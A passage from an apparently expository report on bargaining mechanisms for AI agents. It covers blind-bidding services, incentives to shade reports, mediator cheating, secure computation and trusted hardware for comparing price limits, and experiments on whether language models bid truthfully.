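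Gertner and Miller wanted courts to provide the escrow automatically, because a party that suggests it may reveal that its case is weak. They expected the same difficulty in property sales, where a buyer usually knows its own limit before the two sides can agree on a procedure. A marketplace for AI agents could avoid this problem by making the mediator the default.

### Double-blind bidding

The American company Cybersettle began settling insurance claims online in 1998 with a procedure much like the escrow. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the procedure.

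1. The insurer enters three offers, one for each round.
2. The claimant's lawyer, who can't see them, enters three demands.
3. The system compares the first offer with the first demand, then the second pair, then the third.
4. In the first round in which the offer exceeds the demand, the case settles at the midpoint.

If the insurer enters $8,000, $12,000 and $16,000, and the lawyer enters $20,000, $15,000 and $14,000, the first two rounds fail and the case settles at $15,000 in the third.

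Lawyers and insurers used the service. Claims Journal's *Cybersettle Reaches 100,000th Transaction* (2004) reported that claimants' lawyers responded to almost half of the offers their opponents entered. Cybersettle's chief executive told *Government Technology* magazine that about 60% of cases settled within 60 days and that most were worth less than $50,000. A 60% settlement rate is hard to reconcile with a response rate below half unless insurers entered many claims more than once or some cases settled outside the system.

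New York City began using Cybersettle in February 2004. According to PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004), the first settlement paid $17,500 for a child's broken wrist, and the city expected to put 9,000 claims through the system in a year. The Civil Justice Council's *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015), a report by an advisory group in England, repeats an assertion that the city submitted just over 1,200 claims, 66% of which settled within 30 days.

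These numbers come largely from the company and its customers and have no comparison group. The city's deputy comptroller for claims said the city settled 98% of its cases anyway, so the main benefit was probably speed. The Civil Justice Council report says some competitors closed after Cybersettle obtained a patent, and Cybersettle's own status was unclear by 2015. The limited spread of blind bidding is therefore weak evidence about how well it works.

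### Shading a sealed bid

An agent can still gain by misreporting its limit to a mediator that keeps both limits secret and splits the difference. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $70 faces honest sellers, and all limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100. If it reports $70, it trades 70% of the time at an average price of $52.50, for an expected gain of $12.25. If it reports $69, it saves 50 cents in 69% of meetings and loses only deals that would have earned it 50 cents at most. If it reports $46.67, it trades less often, but the average price falls to $35 and its expected gain rises to $16.33.

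Sellers have the same incentive, and when both sides act on it the result is the sealed-offer equilibrium with its $25 gap.

Extra rounds make shading more attractive, because a party loses little by making a greedy first offer if it can try again. Gertner and Miller therefore recommended a single submission unless the parties learn something new in between, for example by exchanging evidence. Cybersettle allowed three rounds per submission, and users could resubmit. Pinsent Masons described a $12.5 million Cybersettle settlement in which the parties needed three submissions in less than 24 hours.

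AI agents could easily resubmit thousands of times. If a seller left its demand unchanged, a buyer's agent could raise its offer a cent at a time until it met that demand, as in Varian's example. A mediator for software agents therefore needs to set a firm cap on submissions and prevent a principal from sending a second agent under another name.

Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, found that when players in a laboratory market could bargain without seeing the amounts of each other's bids, efficiency doubled compared with a mechanism that allowed no bargaining. But some players still lost deals by holding out for a larger share of gains whose size they didn't know.

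### The mediator's own interest

A mediator may also want to make money, for example as a broker who buys from the seller, sells to the buyer and keeps the difference. The broker's most profitable rule in the running example is to arrange a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's. The buyer then pays the seller's limit plus $50, and the seller receives the buyer's limit minus $50. If the seller's limit is $20 and the buyer's is $90, the buyer pays $70, the seller receives $40 and the broker keeps $30.

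Neither agent's report affects its own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Participation is voluntary, and the rule needs no subsidy. But the broker turns away a $40 seller and a $75 buyer who could have gained $35 between them. It keeps an average of $4.17 per meeting, half of the $8.33 in gains its trades create. Truthfulness alone is therefore a poor test of whether a mediator serves its users.

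A fixed fee per completed deal does less damage. New York paid Cybersettle $100 for each successful settlement, according to PropertyCasualty360, which gave the company a reason to arrange more settlements. But even a small fee can cancel out the benefit of using a mediator. If the mediator charges $4 per trade and otherwise runs the best possible rule, the trades have to cover the fee as well as the parties' information rents, so the required gap rises from $25 to $28.

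| Arrangement | Total gains per meeting | Mediator's income | Left for the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule, unpaid mediator | $14.06 | $0 | $14.06 |
| Fixed price of $50, no mediator | $12.50 | $0 | $12.50 |
| Best rule, $4 fee per trade | $13.48 | $1.04 | $12.44 |
| Profit-maximizing broker | $8.33 | $4.17 | $4.17 |

If the mediator charged $4 per trade, the parties would do slightly better with a fixed price and no mediator. Software can probably run the rule for far less, but a marketplace with no competitors could charge more than the service costs.

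### Leaks and undetected cheating

A mediator has to keep the limits secret even if it has no stake in the deal. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story that Moldovanu and Tietzel analyzed in 1998. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he gave his lawyer a secret reserve price and asked the publisher for a bid. Under these rules, a bid at or above the reserve buys the item at the reserve price, so the bidder has no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. But the lawyer told the publisher the reserve, and the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

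The leak didn't lower the price, because a higher bid would also have bought the poem at the reserve, but it kept Goethe from getting the information he wanted. Under other rules, a leak also costs the seller money. If a $75 buyer learns that the seller has reported $40 under the truthful version of sealed offers, it can report $65 and pay $51.67 instead of $55. With a fixed price, neither side can gain from learning the other's limit.

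A mediator can also misstate the result. Suppose it has promised to split the difference, and a seller with a $40 limit and a buyer with a $75 limit both report honestly. They should trade at $57.50. If the mediator deals with each of them separately, it can tell the buyer that the price is $72.50 and the seller that it is $42.50, and keep the $30 difference. The buyer will assume that the seller reported $70, and the seller will assume that the buyer reported $45, so neither will see anything inconsistent with the rule.

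Akbarpour and Li studied this problem for auctions in 2020. They call a mechanism *credible* if its operator cannot profit from breaking the rules in a way that no participant would notice. An auction in which the winner pays the second-highest sealed bid is not credible, because the auctioneer can invent a bid just below the winner's. If the winner pays its own bid, an invented bid earns the auctioneer nothing, but bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. They proved that no revenue-maximizing auction can be sealed-bid, dominant-strategy truthful and credible at once. An auction with openly rising bids can be truthful and credible, but it takes many rounds.

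For one buyer and one seller, a fixed price passes the test. Both know the price beforehand, so a mediator can do nothing unnoticed except call off a deal that both accepted, which earns it nothing. Under more complex rules, the parties can sign a single contract that states the price, which stops the mediator from keeping a difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. But the mediator could still take a bribe from the seller to raise that price.

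An audit can catch such a mediator by comparing the original reports with the announced result. If auditors check a random 5% of meetings, the penalty must exceed $600 to deter a $30 fraud. The agents need signed copies of their reports, since otherwise the mediator could alter the records. However, the audit reveals both limits to another party, and it can't detect a leak like the one by Goethe's lawyer, because the price was still correct.

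Canetti and colleagues consider a trustworthy mediator a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and use cryptography to do without one.

### AI systems as mediators

A language model can serve as a mediator, but recent experiments mostly don't address how it would get honest reports. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents traded two resources in 30 simulated markets. In one version, they negotiated directly. In the other, a third copy of the same model was instructed to maximize the agents' combined gains and proposed a trade that each agent could privately accept or reject.

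With complete information about what the resources were worth to each agent, the mediator came close to the greatest possible total gain. With little or only coarse information, direct negotiation worked better, because the agents could learn from each other's proposals while the mediator had to propose a trade from what it already knew. The experimenters supplied the information, so the agents had no chance to misreport it. The near-perfect result shows that the mediator could find good trades, but it isn't evidence for or against the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit.

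*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a mediator to prevent agents from breaking their agreements. The agents propose and vote on designs for the mediator. In each round, the two sides of a trade then decide separately whether to delegate it to the mediator. If both do, the mediator carries out the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the chosen design determines what happens to that side, and the other can act as it likes. A mediator that cancels the trade in this case protects the side that delegated, but may discourage agents from delegating.

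Other mediators intervene before the bargaining starts. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as a game between the principals. Their mediator, which could be a marketplace, can ban certain models or tools, pay principals for some choices, recommend a pair of agents, or decide what information to release.

One of their invented examples has two principals who each choose between a strong and a cheap model. The second can also buy a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second buys the tool, and their combined payoff is 7.80. If the mediator bans the tool, the combined payoff rises to 8.47, although the second principal's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85.

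In another example, the principals must choose the same communication format but prefer different ones. The mediator promises each principal a bonus for choosing the first format if the other doesn't. This makes the first format the best choice for both, so they choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain by alternating offers. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each chose one of 13 models, and the payoffs were averages over many bargaining conditions. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of 0.073.

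- *Restricting the menu*: allowing only Gemini models raised the total by about 11%. The mediator also had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, because otherwise a second equilibrium appeared that was worse than having no mediator.
- *Recommendations with vouchers*: the mediator recommended a pair of models and paid the principals if both followed its advice. The total rose by about 30%, to 0.095. The vouchers cost 0.007 on average, and even after subtracting them the improvement is about 20%.

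These are calculations from old data, and nobody has tested whether real principals would follow the recommendations. The models are also several generations behind current ones. An advantage of the approach is that the mediator only needs to know how well different pairs of agents tend to do, not anyone's price limit. It can therefore improve the haggling, but each agent still has its reason to bluff.

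### When one platform supplies both agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz note that the platform hosting a negotiation often also provides the models. Anthropic did both in its marketplace experiments, where Claude agents traded on behalf of employees. If the platform can read the agents' instructions, it may see both limits without asking the agents to report them.

The platform can't escape the theorem by ordering every worthwhile trade at the midpoint, which would yield the full $16.67 per meeting if instructions were truthful. A principal that knows how the platform sets the price will shade its instructions, just as it would shade a mandate that its agent had to prove. The $70 buyer, for example, writes $46.67 in its agent's instructions.

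The platform also faces a greater temptation than an ordinary broker. A broker earns only $4.17 because it has to leave the parties an information rent to get honest reports. A platform that already knew the true limits could charge the buyer $70, pay the seller $40 and keep the entire $30. Averaged over all meetings, it would earn $16.67, four times the broker's profit, until principals noticed and stopped revealing their limits.

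The platform could also help one side in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose it sells a premium agent to the seller and secretly gives that agent the buyer's limit. The agent asks for $69, and the buyer accepts. If the agents haggle freely, an outsider can't easily tell whether the seller's agent bargained well or knew the buyer's limit. If the platform has committed to a pricing rule, an auditor can recalculate the price from the two signed reports and find the discrepancy.

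Even with a published rule, though, a platform could use a buyer's limit from one purchase to set the prices it offers that buyer in the next. Some blind-bidding services already learn from their users during a negotiation. SmartsettleONE's algorithms, for example, learn both parties' bidding tactics and nudge them toward a settlement. The Law Gazette reported that the system settled a dispute over about £2,000 in course fees in an English online court within an hour of its first use, after telephone mediation had failed. A principal that uses such a system needs to know whether it retains what it learned about the parties' tactics after the case closes.

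## Comparing limits by cryptography or secure hardware

Two agents can also apply a pricing rule without showing their limits to a mediator. Cryptographic protocols let them compute the result jointly from encrypted inputs, and secure hardware runs the rule in a sealed part of a processor. Neither method, nor a mediator, can raise the gains from trade above the second best. But either method can replace a mediator when the parties know nobody they both trust.

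### The millionaires' problem

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. A buyer and a seller face the same problem if they want to learn only whether their limits leave room for a deal.

Yao's solution uses public-key encryption, so anyone can encrypt a number with the buyer's public key, but only the buyer can decrypt it. Suppose limits are multiples of $10 from $10 to $100, and the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $70.

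1. The seller picks a large random number x and encrypts it with the buyer's key. Call the result k. The seller sends the buyer k − 3, where 3 is one less than its limit in tens of dollars.
2. The buyer decrypts ten consecutive numbers, from k − 3 to k + 6. The fourth is k, which decrypts to x, but the buyer can't tell it from the others.
3. The buyer divides the ten results by a large prime and keeps the remainders. Because its limit is $70, it leaves the first seven alone and adds 1 to the last three. It sends the prime and the ten numbers to the seller.
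4. The seller looks at the fourth number. It matches the remainder of x, so the buyer left it alone, and the buyer's limit must be at least $40.
5. The seller tells the buyer that a deal is possible.

A seller with a limit of $80 would have looked at the eighth number and found it too high by one. The seller can't tell which of the other numbers the buyer changed, because it never knew their original values. Taking remainders stops the seller from checking by encrypting the numbers again.

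The messages get longer as the number of possible limits grows, and bargaining in cents would mean about 10,000 possible limits. Yao therefore also gave a general method, and the amount of work it takes depends on how complicated the computation is. One application he suggested was "oblivious negotiation" over a house. Each side enters its whole bargaining strategy, and both learn only the outcome, such as no deal or a sale at a certain price.

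### Garbled circuits

A common way to do such a computation is a *garbled circuit*. The agents first write their rule as a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. In binary, $70 is 1000110 and $40 is 0101000, and the first digit where they differ shows which is larger. A few dozen gates can make this comparison.

1. One agent, say the seller, picks two random labels for every wire in the network, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
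2. For each gate, the seller makes a table with four entries, one for each combination of input bits. Each entry holds the correct output label, encrypted with the two matching input labels. The seller shuffles the entries and sends all the tables to the buyer.
3. The seller also sends the labels for the bits of its own limit. These are random strings, so the buyer can't read the limit from them.
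4. The buyer needs the labels for its own limit, which only the seller has. It gets them by *oblivious transfer*, a protocol that gives the buyer one label from each pair. The seller doesn't find out which one, and the buyer learns nothing about the other.
5. The buyer now has one label for each wire that enters a gate, so it can decrypt one entry in that gate's table. This gives it a label for the next gate. When it reaches the end, a key from the seller translates the last label into "possible" or "not possible".

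Computing a price as well takes a few more gates. The circuit can split the difference by adding the two limits and halving the sum. For the truthful version of sealed offers, it checks that the buyer's reported limit is at least $25 above the seller's, then computes the price as (s + b + 50)/3. The price is the only number it shows the two agents.

In this basic form, a dishonest seller could send a different circuit, such as one that outputs the buyer's limit. More elaborate versions add checks to detect when a party departs from the protocol.

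### False inputs, revealing outputs and repeated queries

Yao noted that no protocol can stop a party from acting as if it had a different input. A seller with a limit of $40 might enter $70 in an overlap test. If the result is "possible", the seller learns that the buyer will pay at least $70 and can hold out for that price. If the result is "not possible" and the agents may go on haggling anyway, the seller has lost nothing by lying. A negative result therefore has to end the negotiation. Even then, the seller will overstate its limit, because it faces the same choice as when it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Adding a pricing rule to the circuit gives the agents the same reasons to misstate their limits as they would have with a mediator that applied the same rule.

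As with a mediator, the price can reveal the other side's input. If the circuit splits the difference, a buyer that reported $80 and sees a price of $70 knows that the seller reported $60. Under the truthful version of sealed offers, a buyer that reported $70 and pays $53.33 can solve for the seller's $40. Encryption can't prevent this, because the buyer uses only its own input and a result it is entitled to see. A fixed price of $50 reveals much less, because a completed deal shows only that the seller's limit is at most $50 and the buyer's is at least $50, but it also achieves less of the possible gains.

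Even a one-bit answer reveals the limit if an agent can ask often enough. For example, if the seller's limit is $40, a buyer's agent can find it by running the overlap test with a series of invented limits.

| Buyer enters | Result | Seller's limit must be |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Possible | $0 to $50 |
| $25 | Not possible | $26 to $50 |
| $38 | Not possible | $39 to $50 |
| $44 | Possible | $39 to $44 |
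| $41 | Possible | $39 to $41 |
| $40 | Possible | $39 or $40 |
| $39 | Not possible | $40 |

Seven runs are enough for whole dollars and 14 for cents. As with a mediator, the defense is a firm cap on attempts per principal. The agents could also lock in their inputs before the first run and have the circuit reject any other input later.

An overlap test is more useful when both sides mainly want to avoid wasting effort. Huberman and Hogg (2021), in *Privacy and data balkanization*, proposed one for organizations that might trade data, because regulatory approvals can cost them a lot before they know whether a deal is possible. The buyer encrypts its bid, the seller encrypts a list of prices it would accept, and a match shows that a deal is possible. Huberman and Hogg assume that the parties follow the protocol because they value their reputations. A seller that listed every possible price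 would always get a match.

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, built an overlap test into agents that bargain over insurance and business purchases from the user's own device. The test took 120 milliseconds on a fast device. The agents then haggle, and each offer comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the other side that the offer lies within the agent's private price range without revealing anything more. The proof doesn't discourage shading, since a shaded offer also lies within the range. They report that the overlap test raised the success rate by 8% by eliminating futile negotiations, but leaving out hopeless cases would raise the rate even if the agents closed no additional deals.

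### Who learns the result first

In a garbled circuit, the agent that evaluates the tables sees the result first. A buyer in that role that reported $80 and sees a price of $70 could pretend the connection failed. It would then know the seller reported $60 and could offer $61 in an ordinary negotiation, while the seller would have learned nothing.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties can't rule out this kind of advantage in general. Suppose two agents toss a coin over the internet to decide which of them makes the offer. Throughout the protocol, each agent has a default result to use if the other disappears. The two defaults are unrelated at the start and must agree at the end, so at some point one agent has information about the result that the other lacks. That agent can quit or continue depending on which result it prefers. Cleve showed that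 if honest agents always agree, one of them can shift the other's odds by at least 1/(8r + 2), where r is the number of rounds. This is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 percentage points for 100 rounds. Cleve also described a protocol in which the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so agents can make cheating less profitable by exchanging more messages.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can run the overlap test with complete fairness, meaning that if either gets the result, so does the other. Researchers had long believed that two parties could compute nothing interesting this way. For example, the limits could be whole dollars from $1 to $100, with a deal possible if the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's.

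1. A preliminary secure computation works out the answer and splits it into pieces that are meaningless on their own. It hides the buyer's copy in the round that matches the buyer's limit, and the seller's copy in the round that matches the seller's limit.
2. The agents exchange pieces for 100 rounds. A buyer with a limit of $70 learns the answer in round 70, and a seller with a limit of $40 learns it in round 40.
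3. If one agent quits before the other has its answer, the other assumes that the quitter's limit was about the number of the current round, and works out the answer itself.

Suppose the seller learns in round 40 that a deal is possible and quits in round 50. The buyer assumes the seller's limit was $49, compares it with its own $70 and correctly concludes that a deal is possible. If the buyer's limit is $40 and the seller's is $70, the buyer learns in round 40 that no deal is possible. When it quits in round 50, the seller assumes the buyer's limit was $50 and correctly concludes that there is no deal. If an agent quits after it learns the result but before the other side does, it always stops between the two limits, so the assumed limit gives the same answer as the real one.

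The number of rounds grows with the number of possible limits, so bargaining in cents would take thousands of rounds. Agreeing to a fixed price is easier because it only requires checking whether both agents say yes, and Gordon and colleagues' method determines this fairly in a small, constant number of rounds. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) examines more broadly which yes-or-no functions allow complete fairness, but a rule that outputs a price is not a yes-or-no function.

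Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, give a different solution that also covers other outputs. Their protocol secretly picks a round in which both parties start receiving the true result. Until then, each sees decoys that resemble the guesses it could have made from its own input. A party that quits can't tell whether the last value was real, and if it was a decoy, both are left with guesses. They prove that following the protocol is an equilibrium if each party would strictly prefer to take part honestly when a trusted mediator did the computation. But the payoffs in their model depend only on who ends up with the correct result, so the model doesn't cover a buyer that quits because it hopes for a better price than the correct one.

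### From sugar beets to ransoms

Danish farmers used secure computation in 2008 to trade the right to grow sugar beets, an early application that Canetti and colleagues cite. The farmers sold their crop to a single company, Danisco, which could have learned from their bids how profitable each farm was. About 1,200 farmers submitted encrypted bids. Danisco, the growers' association and a research team jointly computed the market price, and none of them could read the bids on its own. The cryptography kept the bids private, but competition discouraged farmers from shading them, because one farmer among so many could hardly move the price.

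A bargain between two parties has no such competition. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a pricing rule for a two-party bargain and implemented it in a garbled circuit. An attacker has encrypted a company's files and sells the key that unlocks them. The victim's losses grow while the two haggle, so the rule is meant to produce a quick agreement. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two parties' limits are independent and evenly spread over the same range, and that attackers deliver the key because they care about their reputation.

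The rule has two adjustable probabilities. At one permitted setting, a victim with a limit of $80 on the $0–$100 scale faces three possibilities.

- If the attacker reports a limit of $40 or less, the victim pays $40 for the key.
- If the attacker reports more than $40 but no more than $80, a coin toss decides whether the victim pays $80 or gets the key for nothing.
- If the attacker reports more than $80, there is no deal.

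Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that honesty is best for both sides, but it holds only for the victim, and only if the attacker is honest. An attacker whose true limit is $60 loses $20 by reporting it honestly, because it receives an average of $40 for a key it values at $60. By reporting $90, it would avoid the deal and lose nothing. The proof assumes that the honest payoff is the best available even when it is negative. Across all victims, an attacker with a limit of $40 loses an average of $3 if it is honest and gains an average of $1 if it claims $80.

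The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem predicts this kind of failure. The rule completes a deal whenever the victim's reported limit is higher than the attacker's, and the attacker receives exactly what the victim pays, so the rule can't be both truthful and voluntary.

The cryptographic part works better. The victim prepares the circuit and the attacker evaluates it. Both contribute random bits to the coin toss, and the circuit combines them so that neither party controls the result. A run took 19 milliseconds with 256 possible limits, and 52 milliseconds with 65,536 possible limits and more precise probabilities. Both parties' programs ran on the same laptop, so these times don't include internet delays.

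Two of the earlier problems remain. A victim that pays $40 under this version of the rule reveals that its limit was $80. The attacker also sees the result first, so when the coin toss requires it to hand over the key for nothing, it can blame a technical fault and ask for another run.

### Hidden prices that the buyer can check

In all these protocols both parties know the rule, and the cryptography hides their limits. Canetti and colleagues hide the rule itself, because they are concerned that a price can reveal a trade secret. In the running example, a buyer that sees a take-it-or-leave-it price of $70 can infer that the seller's limit is $40. The seller could keep its price secret until the buyer has stated a value, but then the buyer needs assurance that the seller won't change the price after hearing that value.

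The solution starts with a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The seller can't change what is inside, and the buyer can't read it until the seller opens it. Here is Canetti and colleagues' simplest pricing example with very small numbers and a price of $50.

1. Both sides use the prime number 23 and two randomly chosen bases, 2 and 3. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.
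2. In tens of dollars, the price is 5, or 101 in binary. For each 1, the seller raises 3 to a secret random power, and for each 0 it raises 2 to a secret random power. With the powers 4, 6 and 2, the results are 12, 18 and 9, which the seller sends to the buyer.
3. The buyer states how much the item is worth to it.
4. If it says $60, the seller reveals the price and the three powers. The buyer checks that they produce 12, 18 and 9, and pays $50.
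5. If it says $30, there is no sale, and the seller proves that its price is at least $40, or 100 in binary. For this it only has to show that the first digit is 1, which means showing that it knows a power of 3 that gives 12.

The seller can show this without revealing the power, which is 4. It picks another secret power, say 5, and sends the remainder of 3⁵, which is 13. The buyer replies with a random number, say 3. The seller then computes 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 and sends 6, because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps. The buyer checks that 3⁶ and 13 × 12³ leave the same remainder, which is 16. The secret 5 hides the 4. A seller that didn't know the power could prepare for one possible reply, but not for all of them.

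With numbers this small, the seller could cheat. The tenth power of 2 also leaves a remainder of 12, so the seller could open the first digit as a 0 and turn its $50 price into $10. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find such a second opening in a reasonable time, although a large quantum computer could. An honest participant needs so little computing power that Canetti and colleagues think a smartwatch could run their examples.

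As in Goethe's sale, the buyer has no reason to understate its value. Goethe could have used this method instead of relying on his lawyer to keep the reserve price secret. But the seller learns the buyer's value even when there is no sale, and could use it against the buyer next time. An earlier version of the work described how to hide the buyer's report too. Hiding the price also doesn't make the seller honest about its own limit, so the expected gains from trade are the same as with an open take-it-or-leave-it offer.

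The simplest example needs no proof about incentives, because honesty is best for the buyer at any price. A proof is needed in another example, where the seller sets one secret price for a 50% chance of getting the item and a second secret price for the other 50%. The buyer reports a value, and the rule compares half of that value with each price. If half the value is below the first price, the buyer gets nothing. If it covers only the first price, the buyer gets the 50% chance. If it covers both, the buyer gets the item for certain and pays both prices.

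Suppose the first price is $30 and the second $20. A buyer that values the item at $55 gets nothing if it is honest, because half of $55 is less than $30. If it claims $60, it gets the item for $50 and gains $5. Canetti and colleagues show that a buyer can't gain by lying as long as the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that its hidden prices meet this condition by comparing their binary digits, the same way it proved that its price was at least $40.

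The approach extends to any mechanism that can be written in bits, including those with many participants. The designer first proves that the hidden rule is truthful and voluntary, and later proves that the announced result followed from it. In the general version, each participant sends only its report, as it would to an ordinary mediator.

### Secure hardware and the NDAI proposal

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read its memory. The hardware can also prove which program it is running, which is called *attestation*. It computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. An agent sends its secrets only if the fingerprint matches that of a version its principal has approved, and it encrypts them so that nothing outside the environment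 can read them. In Roy and Singh's system, this check took 45 milliseconds per session.

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) apply such hardware to the sale of inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. The paper proposes letting AI agents examine and discuss the invention inside the hardware.

1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the investor gives its agent a budget.
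2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the session, including everything the investor's agent has learned.

Suppose the invention is worth $100 with the investor's help and $40 without it. Without protection, the inventor discloses nothing and keeps its $40. Inside the secure hardware, the agents split the additional $60 equally, so the price is $70 and the investor gains $30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale are the only equilibrium when the agents serve their principals perfectly and the hardware is sufficiently secure.

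This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the model leaves no private limits once the agents start to bargain. The investor's agent inspects the invention and sees what it is worth, and everyone knows what share of that value the inventor could earn alone. In an ordinary purchase, the agent can inspect only the limit its principal has written down, and attestation doesn't show whether that limit is true.

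Even in this setting, the investor can shade its offer by limiting its agent's budget. If the investor gives its agent only $45, the agent can't pay more, and an inventor that would earn $40 alone might accept $45. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the investor would lose every invention whose owner could earn more than $45 alone, and that an inventor could respond by disclosing less.

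A budget cap also protects the investor from its own agent's mistakes. If the inventor's share of the value is 60% and the most valuable invention is worth 1, the investor's expected gain disappears once errors in the agent's payments reach 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one. The inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low, so large underpayment errors lose deals but don't make the inventor sell for too little.

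The proposal depends on the hardware staying secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that some number k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider has a chance p of being caught and the penalty is C, the largest value that the arrangement protects is

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. If stealing the secret takes three providers, the limit rises to $21 million, but it falls to $1.1 million if the chance of detection is only 10%. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor would disclose only part of it. The formula assumes that a thief would face the penalty, but an anonymous hacker may not. Stephenson and colleagues also warn of attackers with physical access to the machine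 and of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a program takes to run.

### Choosing between cryptography and hardware

The reported times come from different machines and tasks, so they show only the rough scale of the costs.

| Method | What the parties have to trust | Reported time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuit with a pricing rule | Hard mathematical problems and correct software | 19–52 ms, without network delays | Short rules that use a few numbers |
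| Encrypted overlap test | The same | 120 ms | Avoiding negotiations that can't succeed |
| Zero-knowledge proof with an offer | The same | 80 ms to create | Showing that a hidden number meets a condition |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer, the chip and whoever has physical access to it | 45 ms to check the code | Agents that read documents or hold conversations |

Secure hardware has little advantage over cryptography for a pricing rule that compares two numbers, because the cryptographic delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters and cryptography doesn't require the parties to trust a chip maker. Hardware is more practical when an AI agent has to run inside the protected computation. A language model performs billions of operations for each word, which is far too many for a garbled circuit, whereas a trusted execution environment can run ordinary programs.

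Inspecting an invention is also hard to replace with a list of proofs. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who receives a proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers that the "machine" is an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because a competitor may benefit just from knowing that something is possible. In theory, indistinguishability obfuscation could hide the workings of a whole program without special hardware, but it is not yet practical.

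When agents bargain over a price, a designer can often keep the language model out of the protected computation. Each agent runs on its own principal's computer, where it reads the documents and sets a limit, and sends only that number to the garbled circuit. The other side never handles the documents, and a flaw in someone else's chip can't expose them.

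## Getting true limits in and holding both sides to the result

A garbled circuit or a secure processor applies the agreed rule correctly to whatever numbers it receives. The rule can still fail if those numbers are wrong, if one side refuses to take part, or if the two sides keep bargaining after it rules out a trade. These failures matter most for the truthful version of sealed offers, the rule with the $25 cutoff, which yields more than a fixed price of $50 ($14.06 per meeting against $12.50) but requires more from the agents and their principals.

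### Mistaken and false mandates

A principal often has only a rough idea of its limit, and its agent may misread what the principal says, as the agents in Project Swap often did.

Small errors in the reported limit cost the principal little. Suppose a buyer would pay $70, but its agent reports $65. The buyer misses every seller with a limit between $40 and $45 but pays $1.67 less to the sellers it still trades with, so its expected gain falls only from $10.13 to $10.00 per meeting. Sellers lose an average of $1.25 per meeting, ten times as much as the buyer. A principal therefore has little reason to work out its limit precisely, even though its trading partners would benefit.

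Some principals will write a false limit on purpose. A buyer used to haggling may tell its agent that its limit is $55 instead of $70, so that the agent can't give too much away. Under the truthful rule, this reduces the buyer's expected gain to $9.00. To give its true limit, the principal has to understand this and trust the agent to pass the number on unchanged. If the principal shades its mandate and the agent then shades its report, they lose even more deals.

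A fixed price is less sensitive to mistakes about limits. At $50, the buyer only has to know whether the item is worth more than $50 to it, so a buyer that believes its limit is $55 when it is actually $70 still gives the right answer.

### Do language models report truthfully?

An agent with the right mandate still has to report it truthfully. Several experiments have tested language models in mechanisms where honesty is the best choice whatever the other participants do. Most used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

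In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran such an auction 30 times with each of two Meta models. Three agents bid for one item, which was worth 90 to the agent that should have won it. That agent won every auction. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

These errors didn't change who won, so an auditor who looked only at the results would have given both models a perfect score. But they would have mattered in a two-party bargain. Under the rule with the $25 cutoff, a buyer with a $90 limit that reports $75 would lose the trade with any seller whose limit is between $50 and $65. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could replace the model behind its agent and change how honestly the agent reports without anyone noticing.

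*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares two forms of the second-price auction. In the sealed form, three agents each submit one bid. In the clock form, the price rises in small steps and each agent decides whether to stay in or drop out. The last agent remaining wins and pays the price at which its last rival dropped out. The agents' values ranged from $0 to $49. The table gives the average difference between an agent's bid and its true value.

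| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
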